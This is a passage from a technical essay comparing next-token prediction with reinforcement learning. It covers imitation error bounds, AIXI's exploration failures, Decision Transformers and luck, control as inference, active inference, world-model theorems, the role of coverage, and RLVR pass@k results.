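where R is the largest total reward an episode can give and |Π| is the number of policies in the set. The length of the task does not appear. With a million possible policies and δ = 0.05, 1,400 demonstrations are enough to keep the shortfall to a tenth of R, whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000. The longer episodes need a much lower error rate per step, but each demonstration also contains more steps to learn from.

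The task's length can still matter in several ways. If every step can earn up to 1, then R grows with length, and so does the shortfall. If the learner uses separate parameters for each step, a longer task means more to learn. If the expert sometimes acts at random and there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, and querying the expert during training doesn't remove this in general. Length can also matter if the learner can't represent the expert's policy. That may explain the kart result, since the kart's controller was a simple linear formula that probably couldn't reproduce a person's steering.

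Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall did not grow significantly with episode length in experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow in a task where the model had to close brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex policy.

Transformers share their weights across steps and train on the logarithmic loss, so the favourable result covers an important part of how language models work. Drift is therefore a weaker objection to learning from records than it seemed in 2010. But human authors don't always write the same thing in the same situation, and they know things that the text omits, so hidden information like that in the previous two examples can still cause trouble.

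### What the agent never tries

Next-token training gives a model the right answer whatever it predicted, but an agent, such as a chess program trained by self-play, learns only about the actions it tries. For example, a gambler might have a choice between a slot machine that pays out 50 per cent of the time and another that pays out 90 per cent of the time. If she believes the second pays out only 40 per cent of the time, she may play the first all day. Her predictions about the first machine will become excellent, but she will never learn that the second is better.

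Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which adds planning to Solomonoff's predictor, shows that even ideal prediction doesn't solve this problem. AIXI considers every environment ν that a computer program could describe and gives each a weight w, which is usually larger for shorter programs. If the agent takes actions a, the probability of observations and rewards e is

ξ(e | a) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e | a).

AIXI uses Solomonoff's sum with actions as an extra input. It doesn't predict its own actions, so it avoids the self-delusions described above. To choose an action, it looks ahead through the possible sequences of actions and observations, weights the rewards by their probabilities, and assumes it will make the best choice at each later step. It takes the first action of the best plan, updates the probabilities after seeing what happens, and plans again.

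Only part of Solomonoff's guarantee survives this change. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI would still, on average, end up acting optimally in every computable environment. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the key idea of his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Experimenting usually means giving up some reward now, and AIXI does it only if it expects to gain more later. Once it no longer expects that, it stops experimenting and so stops receiving the evidence that could change its estimate.

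Leike and Hutter construct an extreme case, which they call the *dogmatic prior*. It can be built around any computable policy, such as always pressing the same button. The prior gives 99 per cent of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. The ordinary mixture gets the other 1 per cent. While the agent follows the policy, the two make identical predictions, so no observation shifts the weights. If the highest possible reward is 1, the agent expects at most 0.01 from trying another button. It will keep pressing its usual button if it expects more than that from it.

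A bad choice of prior weights does far less harm to a predictor than to an agent. Changing the programming language in Solomonoff induction adds at most a fixed amount to the total error, because new data keep correcting the predictions. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* treated how far ahead AIXI plans as its only significant arbitrary feature. Leike and Hutter show that the choice of language matters too, and that a bad one can make AIXI perform almost as badly as any computable policy. The languages they use to show this are contrived, but they argue that, whatever the language, acting on such a prior leads to too little exploration.

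Researchers can repair this by making the agent explore more than it thinks worthwhile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks an environment with probability proportional to its current weight and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Under the dogmatic prior, about one draw in a hundred would come from the ordinary mixture. Eventually the agent would press another button, receive some reward and discover that the threat was false.

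Suppose one of two doors leads to a lifetime of reward, the other leads to permanent zero reward, and nothing visible distinguishes them. An agent on its own must risk all its future reward to learn which is which, and if it chooses wrong, the knowledge is useless. The usual standard, *asymptotic optimality*, doesn't count this loss because it requires only that the agent eventually do as well as it still can. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that an agent which destroys itself on the first step meets the standard, since no later action could earn it anything.

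The usual argument for experience is that exploration lets a learner discover facts that nobody has recorded. For irreversible traps, records are the better source, because a learner can find out from what happened to other people which actions to avoid, without making a mistake it could not survive.

### Does predicting text give a model of the world?

Patel suggested that predicting trillions of words requires a world model. Sutton replied that language models predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that mimicking people who have a model of the world is different from having one.

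But text also records what happened after an action, such as an opponent's reply in chess, the result of an experiment or what a computer printed after a command. A model could in principle predict all of these without representing what produced them, so whether a given model represents those causes is an empirical question.

Chess gives some evidence that a model trained on prediction learns more than phrases. The transformers in *Transcendence* learned to play from lists of moves alone. To choose legal moves in a game no one has played before, a network needs to track in some form where the pieces are, which the move list never states outright. Outside games, Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, cite a finding by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that language models form internal representations of space and time, which they describe as working like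 literal world models.

Sutton could answer that neither chess nor the map of cities is the hard case. He told Patel that mathematics is mostly computing what follows from assumptions, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. Chess is closer to mathematics, because its rules determine what every move does. A map of where cities are is knowledge of the physical world and would help someone decide which way to drive, but it contains little information about what happens when someone changes something.

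In the hospital example, a model of the hospital's records correctly predicts what will happen to patients, which is more than Sutton allows. But its predictions are about patients whom doctors selected for each treatment, and they fail if the model starts choosing the treatments itself. The better version of Sutton's claim is that a model learns from predicting text what happened after people acted, in the circumstances in which they acted. The model's own actions may or may not have the same results.

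Ma and Narayanan go further and argue that an agent needs interaction to understand cause and effect, though not to predict well. Part of their evidence is that language models perform better when they can use tools and see the results. The argument holds for causes that nobody has investigated, but a model can learn about others by reading, for example, a published trial of treatments A and B. It still can't learn from published text what its last command did to the computer it is using.

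## Can either problem be turned into the other?

In computer science, a *reduction* rewrites one problem as another, so that any method for solving the second also solves the first. For example, multiplication reduces to addition because 4 × 7 is 7 + 7 + 7 + 7. But multiplying by four million this way is inefficient, so a correct reduction can still lose whatever made the original problem easy. Researchers have tried to reduce prediction to action and action to prediction, and the attempts in both directions lose something.

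### Prediction as a kind of action

Suppose a language model treats every token as an action. It samples a token, receives a reward of 1 if the token matches the recorded text and 0 if it doesn't, and moves on to the next. If the model gives the recorded token a probability of p, its expected reward is p. A learning rule that raises the expected reward changes the weights in the direction

∇p = p × ∇log p,

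where ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. Next-token training follows ∇log p. The direction is the same, but the RL update is only p times as large. If a chess model gives Nf3 a probability of 0.60 and Bc4 0.10, its RL update is 60 per cent of the usual size when the player chose Nf3 and 10 per cent when the player chose Bc4. A token with a probability of 0.001 produces a thousandth of the usual update, although surprising tokens are the ones the model most needs to learn about.

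These are averages. In practice, the model would sample the surprising token about once in a thousand attempts and learn nothing from the rest. Next-token training avoids this because the data supplies the correct token every time.

The two rules also lead to different models. If players choose Nf3 60 per cent of the time in some position, log loss is lowest when the model gives Nf3 a probability of 0.60, but expected reward is highest when the model always plays Nf3. A model that always plays Nf3 is useless for compression because it gives every other move a probability of zero. Changing the reward for each match from 1 to 1/p cancels the extra factor and restores the next-token update on average. So the reduction can work, but it produces ordinary next-token prediction with a lot of added noise.

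The reduction also leaves out most of what makes acting difficult. The model's actions never change what comes next, so it doesn't need to explore or work out which earlier action led to a delayed reward, and its mistakes can't lead it into unfamiliar situations. The reduction shows that learning to act is, in general, at least as hard as learning to predict, but not whether it is harder.

### Is reward enough?

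David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed a much broader reduction in *Reward is Enough* (2021). They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving an agent's goal of maximising reward in its environment. To get nuts, for example, a squirrel has to recognise them, remember where it buried them and cope with other squirrels. On this view, an agent learns to predict to the extent that prediction helps it get reward. Silver and his colleagues argue that prediction alone isn't enough for intelligence because it provides no principle for choosing actions.

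Ma and Narayanan similarly argue that predictive models learn how symbols go together but have no ranking of outcomes from good to bad. They broadly accept the reward hypothesis, provided the reward is grounded in real-world utility.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues object to putting everything an agent should care about into one number. In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2022), they argue that agents with several competing aims need a separate reward for each. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which Singh and Precup wrote with David Abel and others, proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

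Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms and should turn the same way in both, either left or right. If turning left in both rooms earns 10 and turning right in both also earns 10, the four rewards, one for each direction in each room, add up to 20. The two mixed behaviours, left-right and right-left, use the same four rewards, so at least one of them must earn 10 or more. No choice of these four rewards can therefore make both consistent behaviours earn more than both mixed ones. A reward that also depends on the robot's previous turn solves the problem, so this result restricts the form of the reward more than it weakens the hypothesis.

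A more serious weakness for comparing the two kinds of learning is that the hypothesis explains what abilities are for but very little about what it takes to acquire them. Silver and his co-authors offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. Reward might be enough in principle but still require more trial and error than is practical.

### Action as a kind of prediction

The opposite reduction trains a model to predict which action came before a good result. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposes giving the system the desired reward as an input. The system trains on its own past actions, with the reward they earned as the input. If it earned 7 points between steps 20 and 50, its actions become an example of how to earn 7 points in 30 steps. Any two moments can be the start and end, so one trial of 1,000 steps provides about half a million examples.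 At test time, a user can ask for more points in less time and hope the system generalises.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar idea to fixed records, using the same type of network as GPT. Each recorded episode was written as a sequence of returns, situations and actions, where the *return* at each step is the total reward from that step to the end. The network learned to predict each action from what came before it. A user enters a desired return, and the network outputs an action. The program then subtracts the resulting reward from the desired return, and the process repeats.

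In the Decision Transformer paper's simplest example, the records are random walks on a small graph, with a penalty of 1 for every step before reaching the goal. When asked for the highest possible return, the network finds the shortest path by choosing the steps that preceded the quickest arrivals, even though its training records included no expert examples. On simulated walking tasks, where 100 is an expert's score, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7. Behaviour cloning averaged 46.4, and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), then a leading reinforcement learning method for fixed records, averaged 63.9. On these tasks, at least, asking a predictor for a good result worked as well as reinforcement learning.

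### Asking for a lucky result

Those tasks involve very little chance, which matters a great deal. Suppose a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise pays nothing, while a safe choice always pays 5. In 1,000 records, people chose each option 500 times. About 50 of the gamblers won 10, and nobody who played safe did. A model trained on these records and asked for a return of 10 will therefore gamble every time, earning 1 on average instead of 5.

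More records won't help, because the prediction is correct: everyone who got 10 really did gamble. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula. With unlimited data, a model asked for a return of g in situation s chooses action a with probability

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

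where β is how often people in the records chose that action. For the gamble, this is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05, which equals 1. The formula asks how likely an action is given the result, and a good decision depends on the average result given the action.

Here a user could fix the problem by asking for 5, but that requires knowing the best choice's average return in advance. In another of their examples, no request works. One action returns 1 in 90 per cent of cases, but people chose it only 10 per cent of the time. The other returns 1 in 10 per cent of cases, and people chose it the rest of the time. Each action appears with a return of 1 in 9 per cent of the records, so a model asked for 1 picks between them evenly and gets 1 half the time, whereas always choosing the better action would get it 90 per cent of the time. Asking for 0, the only other return in the records, makes the model nearly always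 choose the worse action.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove when the method works. Suppose a task has H steps with a reward of at most 1 each, the outcome of any step differs from the usual one with probability at most ε, and at least a fraction α of the records achieve the requested return. If the target falls by each reward as the model earns it, the model's average return is below the original target by at most

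ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

With no randomness, ε is 0 and the model gets what the user asked for. The 1/α is there because a very rare result is more likely to be due to luck.

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) state that a model can reliably achieve a requested result exactly when knowing that a record achieved it does not help predict what the environment did. A return of 10 fails this test because it reveals that the gamble succeeded. Their fix, ESPER, sorts records into groups that reveal as little as possible about chance events in the environment, then replaces each record's return with its group's average. In the example, every gamble is labeled 1 and every safe choice 5, so a model asked for the highest label makes the safe choice.

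On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER raised the score from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. CQL scored 0.61 and 0.70. These are averages of only three runs. ESPER's gains over the original method are clearly larger than the variation between runs, but its lead over CQL in 2048 is only about as large as that variation. ESPER still learns entirely by prediction, but it predicts the average future reward, as the value estimate v does in reinforcement learning for chess. The original reduction had left out this average, and ESPER works by restoring it.

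### Combining parts of different records

The method can fail even without chance. Suppose a journey has two legs. One traveller earned 10 on the first leg and 2 on the second, and another earned 1 and then 10. The best plan combines the two legs that earned 10, for a return of 20, but the highest return in the records is 12. A Decision Transformer given a target of 12 copies the first traveller and earns 10 on the first leg. It then subtracts 10 from the target and takes a second leg that earns the remaining 2.

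Most RL methods combine the legs easily, because they estimate the value of the midpoint separately from how a traveller got there. This is called *stitching*, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its absence the central limitation of Decision Transformers. Models without stitching can also need far more data to learn. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task with no randomness in which the evidence for the better first action appears only in very rare, high returns. Such a model needs around 10^(H/2) records to find that evidence in a task of H steps, or ten billion when H is 20. An ordinary RL method needs only enough records to cover the individual steps.

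Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, restore stitching by setting the target at each point to the highest return that any record achieved from there onwards. On the journey, the target is 12 at the start. After the model earns 10 on the first leg, the target becomes 10 rather than 2. This simple version can still choose the wrong first leg. If the second traveller had earned 12 on the second leg, that traveller's total would be 13, and the model would copy the worse start. Liu and colleagues prove that looking several steps ahead when setting the target can fix this too, and so recover the best policy that the records support. However, using the highest recorded return does not correct for luck, so the target in the gamble would still be 10.

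Later systems also condition the model on other information, such as demonstrations or future situations to aim for. *DT-JEPA* (2026) concludes from this work that the choice of what to condition on is central to how well such policies generalise. Much of the difficulty of acting well has shifted to making that choice.

### Control as inference

There is a more principled way to make this connection. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), Sergey Levine adds an imaginary event O to each step, meaning "this step was optimal", and gives it a probability of exp(r), where r is the reward. (Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, but subtracting a constant from all of them takes care of that.) Conditioning on every step having been optimal gives

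p(τ | O) ∝ p(τ) × exp(Σ r),

where τ is a whole sequence of situations and actions. A sequence becomes more probable the more reward it contains, and choosing an action becomes a matter of inferring what someone would have done if everything had gone well.

Used directly, this approach has the same problem with luck. In the gamble example, after subtracting 10 from each reward, the safe choice has a weight of exp(−5), or 0.007, and the gamble has a weight of 0.1 × exp(0) + 0.9 × exp(−10), or about 0.100. If both actions were equally likely beforehand, the agent gambles 94 per cent of the time, because assuming that everything went well includes assuming that the gamble paid off.

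Levine removes this optimism by allowing the inference to change only the agent's actions and not the environment's probabilities. The best policy is then the one that maximises

E[Σ (r + H(π))],

where E is the average over what the environment might do, and H(π) is the entropy of the agent's choices, which rewards it for keeping several options open. The gamble now counts for its average of 1 and the safe choice for 5, so the agent plays safe about 98 per cent of the time. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness, and several practical RL algorithms use it. The derivation recovers good decisions from probability theory, but only after adding a rule that treats the agent's actions differently from everything else. The *do* in the hospital example served a similar purpose.

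### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses a single principle for perception and action. In his theory, a brain keeps a model of how hidden states s of the world produce observations o, together with a current estimate q of those states. It reduces a quantity called *free energy*,

F = E[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)],

with the average taken over q. F is never smaller than −ln p(o), the same logarithmic cost that next-token training reduces. Better perception therefore means better prediction, much as in a language model.

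Action needs something more. An animal that only wanted predictable observations could stay in a dark, silent room, a well-known objection to the theory. Friston's answer is that the animal's model also contains expectations about the kind of life it leads, such as being warm and fed, and it acts to make them come true. In *Active inference and epistemic value* (2015), Friston and colleagues score a plan π by its *expected free energy*, which can be written approximately as

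G(π) = −E[ln p(o | C)] − E[information gained about s],

and the agent prefers plans with a low G. C stands for its preferences. The first term favours observations the agent wants, and the second favours observations that teach it something. If an observation will settle a question on which the agent is evenly divided, the second term is worth ln 2, or about 0.69.

This gives the agent a reason to explore, which reward alone doesn't always do. But the value of exploring still depends on what the agent already believes. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of the answer to a yes/no question expects to gain at most 0.056 nats of information from settling it, so an agent with something like the dogmatic prior may still never try another button. It is also unclear whether exploration follows from minimising free energy at all. Beren Millidge and colleagues argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*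 (2020) that the most natural extension of free energy to future observations discourages exploration, and that expected free energy is a different quantity.

Either theory lets us write prediction and action as one objective, but that is weak evidence that they are one computational problem, because such a translation is nearly always available. Setting p(o | C) proportional to exp(r) turns any reward r into a preference. An agent that uses this formula still has to learn what its actions do, and the formula doesn't show how much data or computing time that will take.

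### Do capable agents contain predictors?

The reductions so far try to replace one kind of learning with the other. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an agent could become capable without learning to predict. It proves that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model, whether or not anyone trained it to have one. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly.

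"World model" has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Here it means a table of *transition probabilities*, each giving the chance P that an action in one situation leads to a particular next situation. The proof shows how to recover P by offering the agent a series of choices.

Suppose a door opens 30 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it. Someone tells the robot to push the door 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, at most r openings or more than r openings. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A capable robot chooses "more than r" when r is 10 and "at most r" when r is 50. It switches at about 30, so a person who sees only its choices can work out that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time.

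Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem requires only that the agent succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, on goals with up to n steps to complete in order. The estimate P̂ then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 when n is 101 and 0.022 when n is 1,001. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can maintain the same relative success rate on long enough goals. An agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need one, because it has to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work.

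The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations, that the agent can get from any of them to any other, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. It doesn't cover agents that fail completely at some goals, but Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from such agents in an experiment with 20 situations and 5 actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act at random or can't see everything, as long as δ is below one half. The goals still have to refer to the real situation, because if they refer only to what the agent can observe, an agent that observes nothing useful can be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

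So learning from experience can't, in general, avoid the problem of prediction. Even an agent that never trains on a prediction objective may have to learn what a predictor would know. However, the theorem doesn't require the agent to use this knowledge to look ahead, and it covers agents that have many different goals, not a program that only tries to win at chess. The knowledge is also about the effects of the agent's own actions, and predicting human text may or may not teach this.

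Richens and colleagues call learning such a policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, because each determines the other. Someone with an accurate model could in principle work out what to do for any goal, without further experience. But two things can contain the same information and take very different amounts of work to use. A person can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and know exactly what every move does to the board, but still find it hard to work out which move to play.

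## Does prior training on human text make learning from experience easier?

Suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct choices between left and right, with no sign of progress before the last one. Someone who chooses at random opens it about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), while someone who picks the correct direction 90 per cent of the time opens it about once in eight (0.9²⁰ is about 0.12). Neither knows the combination, but learning by trial and error requires successes, and the second person gets them more than 100,000 times as often.

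A base model may give RL the same kind of head start. It has learned from a vast number of proofs and programs what a plausible next line looks like, so its attempts at a new problem succeed far more often than random text would. How much this helps depends on the model's coverage, meaning the probability it assigns to good responses.

### What poor coverage costs

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage with a single number, the *coverage coefficient*:

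C = max π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x),

where x is a prompt, y is a response, π₀ is the starting model, π* is the best policy, and the maximum runs over all prompts and responses. In the lock example, the best policy gives the correct sequence a probability of 1, so C is 1,048,576 for random choices and about 8 for the 90 per cent preference. C is roughly the number of responses someone has to draw from the starting model before a good one turns up by chance, so a lower C means better coverage.

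They count the work of scoring responses separately from that of generating them. Scoring can take much more work, for example when a person has to judge each response or a program has to check a long formal proof. A learner that samples from its current policy and reinforces whatever works can need about C scored responses, while one that chooses its experiments carefully may need far fewer.

Suppose the lock has a display that shows the number of correct choices after each attempt. A person can try any combination and then change one choice at a time. If the number rises, the new direction is correct, and if it falls, the old one was. This takes 21 attempts, even for someone who starts with no idea of the combination. The method doesn't work on the original lock, because a failed attempt there rules out only the combination tried.

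Foster and colleagues assume a similar structure, in which differences in reward depend on a weighted sum of d features of the response. Under this assumption, the number of scored responses an existing algorithm needs grows with d² and doesn't depend on coverage.

But knowing which features a good response has doesn't produce one. The owner of a lock can set any combination directly, whereas nobody can list every possible page of text, so in this framework the learner gets responses only by sampling from the model. Foster and colleagues prove that when there are many features, the number of samples must be at least proportional to

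min(C, exp(R/β)),

unless the learner scores at least an eighth of all possible responses. R is the largest reward, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. (A strong penalty keeps even the best policy close to the starting model, which limits C to exp(R/β).) The proof hides one very good response among many useless ones. A learner can sample from the starting model until the good response appears, or it can search through altered versions of the model for one that favours it, which takes exponentially long in the number of features. Good coverage is therefore unnecessary for economising on scores, but poor coverage sets a lower bound on computation.

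The paper's own algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few scores and not much more computation than this bound. It first draws many pairs of responses from the starting model, but collects scores only for pairs that differ in ways the scored pairs don't yet cover. Most pairs add nothing new, so the number of scores stays small however many responses the algorithm draws. It then uses the scores to estimate the reward, generates responses with higher estimated rewards, collects scores for those, and updates the estimate. To generate a response, it draws from the starting model repeatedly and tends to reject draws with a low estimated reward. It ignores the estimate for responses unlike those it has data on, because an error there could make it favour a worthless response. Even after training, each response takes roughly C draws.

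The guarantee covers only *linear softmax* policies, which have the form

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(θ · φ(x, y) / β),

where φ is the list of features and θ is the list of weights on them. The algorithm learns θ, but φ stays fixed. This resembles a network in which RL adjusts only the last layer. Ordinary RL changes every layer and might create features that the starting model lacked. Foster and colleagues describe the extension to general networks as perhaps the most important question they leave open.

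Exploring step by step can greatly reduce the amount of exploration needed. A person choosing at random gives each correct turn a probability of one half, so the ratio in the formula is 2 for a single turn but 2²⁰ for the whole sequence. If the lock clicked after each correct turn and allowed a second try after a wrong one, anyone could open it in about 30 turns. Foster and colleagues prove that a step-by-step version of their algorithm can depend on the smaller ratio, as long as it can return to a partial response to try another continuation and has features that make the value of a partial response easy to estimate. The original lock has no such features, but in a long proof, a valid lemma might serve the same purpose as a click.

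### Where coverage comes from

Next-token training minimises loss and doesn't directly optimise coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why it tends to improve coverage anyway. The paper uses a more forgiving measure than C, which can become enormous if the model gives even one response far too little probability. For any number N, the measure is the share of responses in the data to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability. If this share is small and the data contain good responses, drawing about N responses from the model and keeping the best will usually give a good one.

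Suppose one response in 1,000 is of a rare kind, and a model trains on 500 examples. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of them is rare. If so, the model that best fits the data gives the rare response a probability of zero, and its expected loss is infinite because −log 0 is infinite. Its coverage is still nearly perfect, because it misses only one response in 1,000.

The same difference matters for long responses. The simplest way to derive good coverage from low loss requires N to be about exp(D/ε), where D is the model's excess loss over a whole response and ε is the failure rate a user will accept. If D is 10 and ε is 0.1, that is e¹⁰⁰ attempts, and D usually grows with response length. Chen and colleagues prove a much better bound for next-token training. In simple models, the neglected share is roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of training examples, and it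 hardly depends on response length. This is because the logarithm in the loss penalises a model so heavily for giving a recorded response almost no probability that the best-fitting model can't do this often.

The model with the lowest loss is not always the best one to start RL from. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, Chen and colleagues saw coverage sometimes get worse while the loss kept falling. This qualifies the finding that models which compress text better score higher on tests.

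The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the true distribution of the data and that a reasonable share of the recorded responses are good. If one recorded answer in ten is correct, a model that covers the records well will cover the correct answers about ten times less well. The theorem gives no guarantee if none of the recorded answers are correct.

### Does RL add anything?

If pretraining supplies the good responses, perhaps all that RL does is make them more frequent. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem is

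1 − (1 − p)^k.

For the lock, the person with the 90 per cent preference has a 12 per cent chance with one attempt, 65 per cent with eight and 98 per cent with 32. The person choosing at random has a 0.02 per cent chance even with 256. Pass@k therefore measures coverage on a scale of attempts, and a problem usually becomes solvable once k is a few times larger than C. (To reduce noise, researchers draw n answers, with n at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random k of them include a correct one.)

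The dispute concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RLVR directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Many people concluded that models could use trial and error to discover new ways of reasoning, such as checking their own work and starting again. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found such behaviour already present in base models, then compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures.

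After RL, the models did much better with one attempt but usually worse with many. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| RL training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

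Both columns can be right. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems on 5 per cent of attempts before RL, and afterwards solves 80 of them every time and the other 20 never. RL has then raised its score with one attempt from 5 to 80 per cent, but lowered its score with 256 attempts from nearly 100 to 80 per cent.

Yue and colleagues also checked which problems the models solved. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once before RL and 19 afterwards, all among the original 23. In a sample of programming problems, a related model solved 23 before RL and 20 afterwards, including one it had not solved before. After RL, the models mostly wrote solutions that the original models were already fairly likely to write, though this comparison used only two problems.

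*Distillation* trains a smaller model to predict solutions written by a stronger one. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. In this comparison, learning from records, unlike learning from experience, widened the range of problems a model could solve. But DeepSeek-R1 had been trained with RL, so the smaller model was learning from a record of another system's experience.

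### Can pass@k settle the matter?

A model can get an answer right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses, the number of attempts in Yue and colleagues' test, have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. To check for lucky guesses, they read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model got 25 very hard ones right at least once, with valid reasoning for 24 of them. On the AIME, after they removed easily guessed questions, the base model had valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge. Programming problems gave similar results, and passing a set of software tests by guessing is very hard. So luck probably doesn't explain the pattern, though they checked few problems by hand.

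A large k also makes "the base model could already do it" a weak claim, because random typing would solve every problem given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical. This is true only for someone who can recognise the right answer. A person who needs one answer and can't check it has a 10 per cent chance of getting a correct one from the base model in the table, and a 28 per cent chance from the trained model.

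The fall at high k might also be a side effect of training too long. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary RL, the model learned to solve some of them but stopped solving other problems that it could solve before, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. The total can therefore stay level or fall even while the model learns to solve new problems. With training restricted to problems that the model had failed in all of eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests.

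Testing only problems that the base model failed can make chance successes look like learning. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it will fail all 256 attempts 60 per cent of the time, and a second round of 256 attempts will include a success 40 per cent of the time, even with no learning in between. A fair comparison therefore has to retest the base model on the same problems too. The result from restricted training is less open to this objection because it comes from comparing scores on whole benchmarks.

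*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes between preserving rare correct solutions, making common ones more reliable and discovering new ones. Ordinary RL rewards all three through a single score, and it is good at making common solutions more reliable. The paper's own training method gets most of its advantage from preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model could occasionally solve.

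### Starting from zero

The usual RL algorithm for language models, GRPO, explains why discovery is hard. It generates a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer the advantage

A = (reward − group average) / spread of rewards in the group.

If every answer fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With groups of 16, the person who chooses the correct turn 90 per cent of the time would have at least one success in 87 per cent of groups, while the person choosing at random would have one in about 0.0015 per cent.

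Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, get around this with a small amount of teaching. They find problems that a model solves rarely or never in 256 attempts, have it imitate a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then run RL. They tested this on five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. Three rounds raised pass@256 on three mathematics tests by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. This shows that a few good examples can give RL successes to reinforce. It doesn't show that trial and error would have found the solutions unaided, and the distillation result suggests that some of the gain came from the teacher.

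A more direct test used no worked solutions. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which the player builds a machine that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen solutions in it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL, which rewarded only programs that passed every check, did not improve the model.

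Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the fraction of checks that its program passed. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 completely correct. When they continued training from there with the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly. The finished model solved all the test puzzles.

This is strong evidence that RL can do more than make common solutions more common, but it doesn't prove that the starting model gave the solutions no probability. If the success rate were one in 20,000, for example, a run of 12,800 failures would be quite likely. At Sun and colleagues' default settings, RL makes 768 attempts per step, so the long flat stretch contained around 350,000 attempts, enough to find solutions that a test with 128 attempts per puzzle would miss. The model had also received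 instruction training after pretraining, so it wasn't purely a product of next-token prediction.

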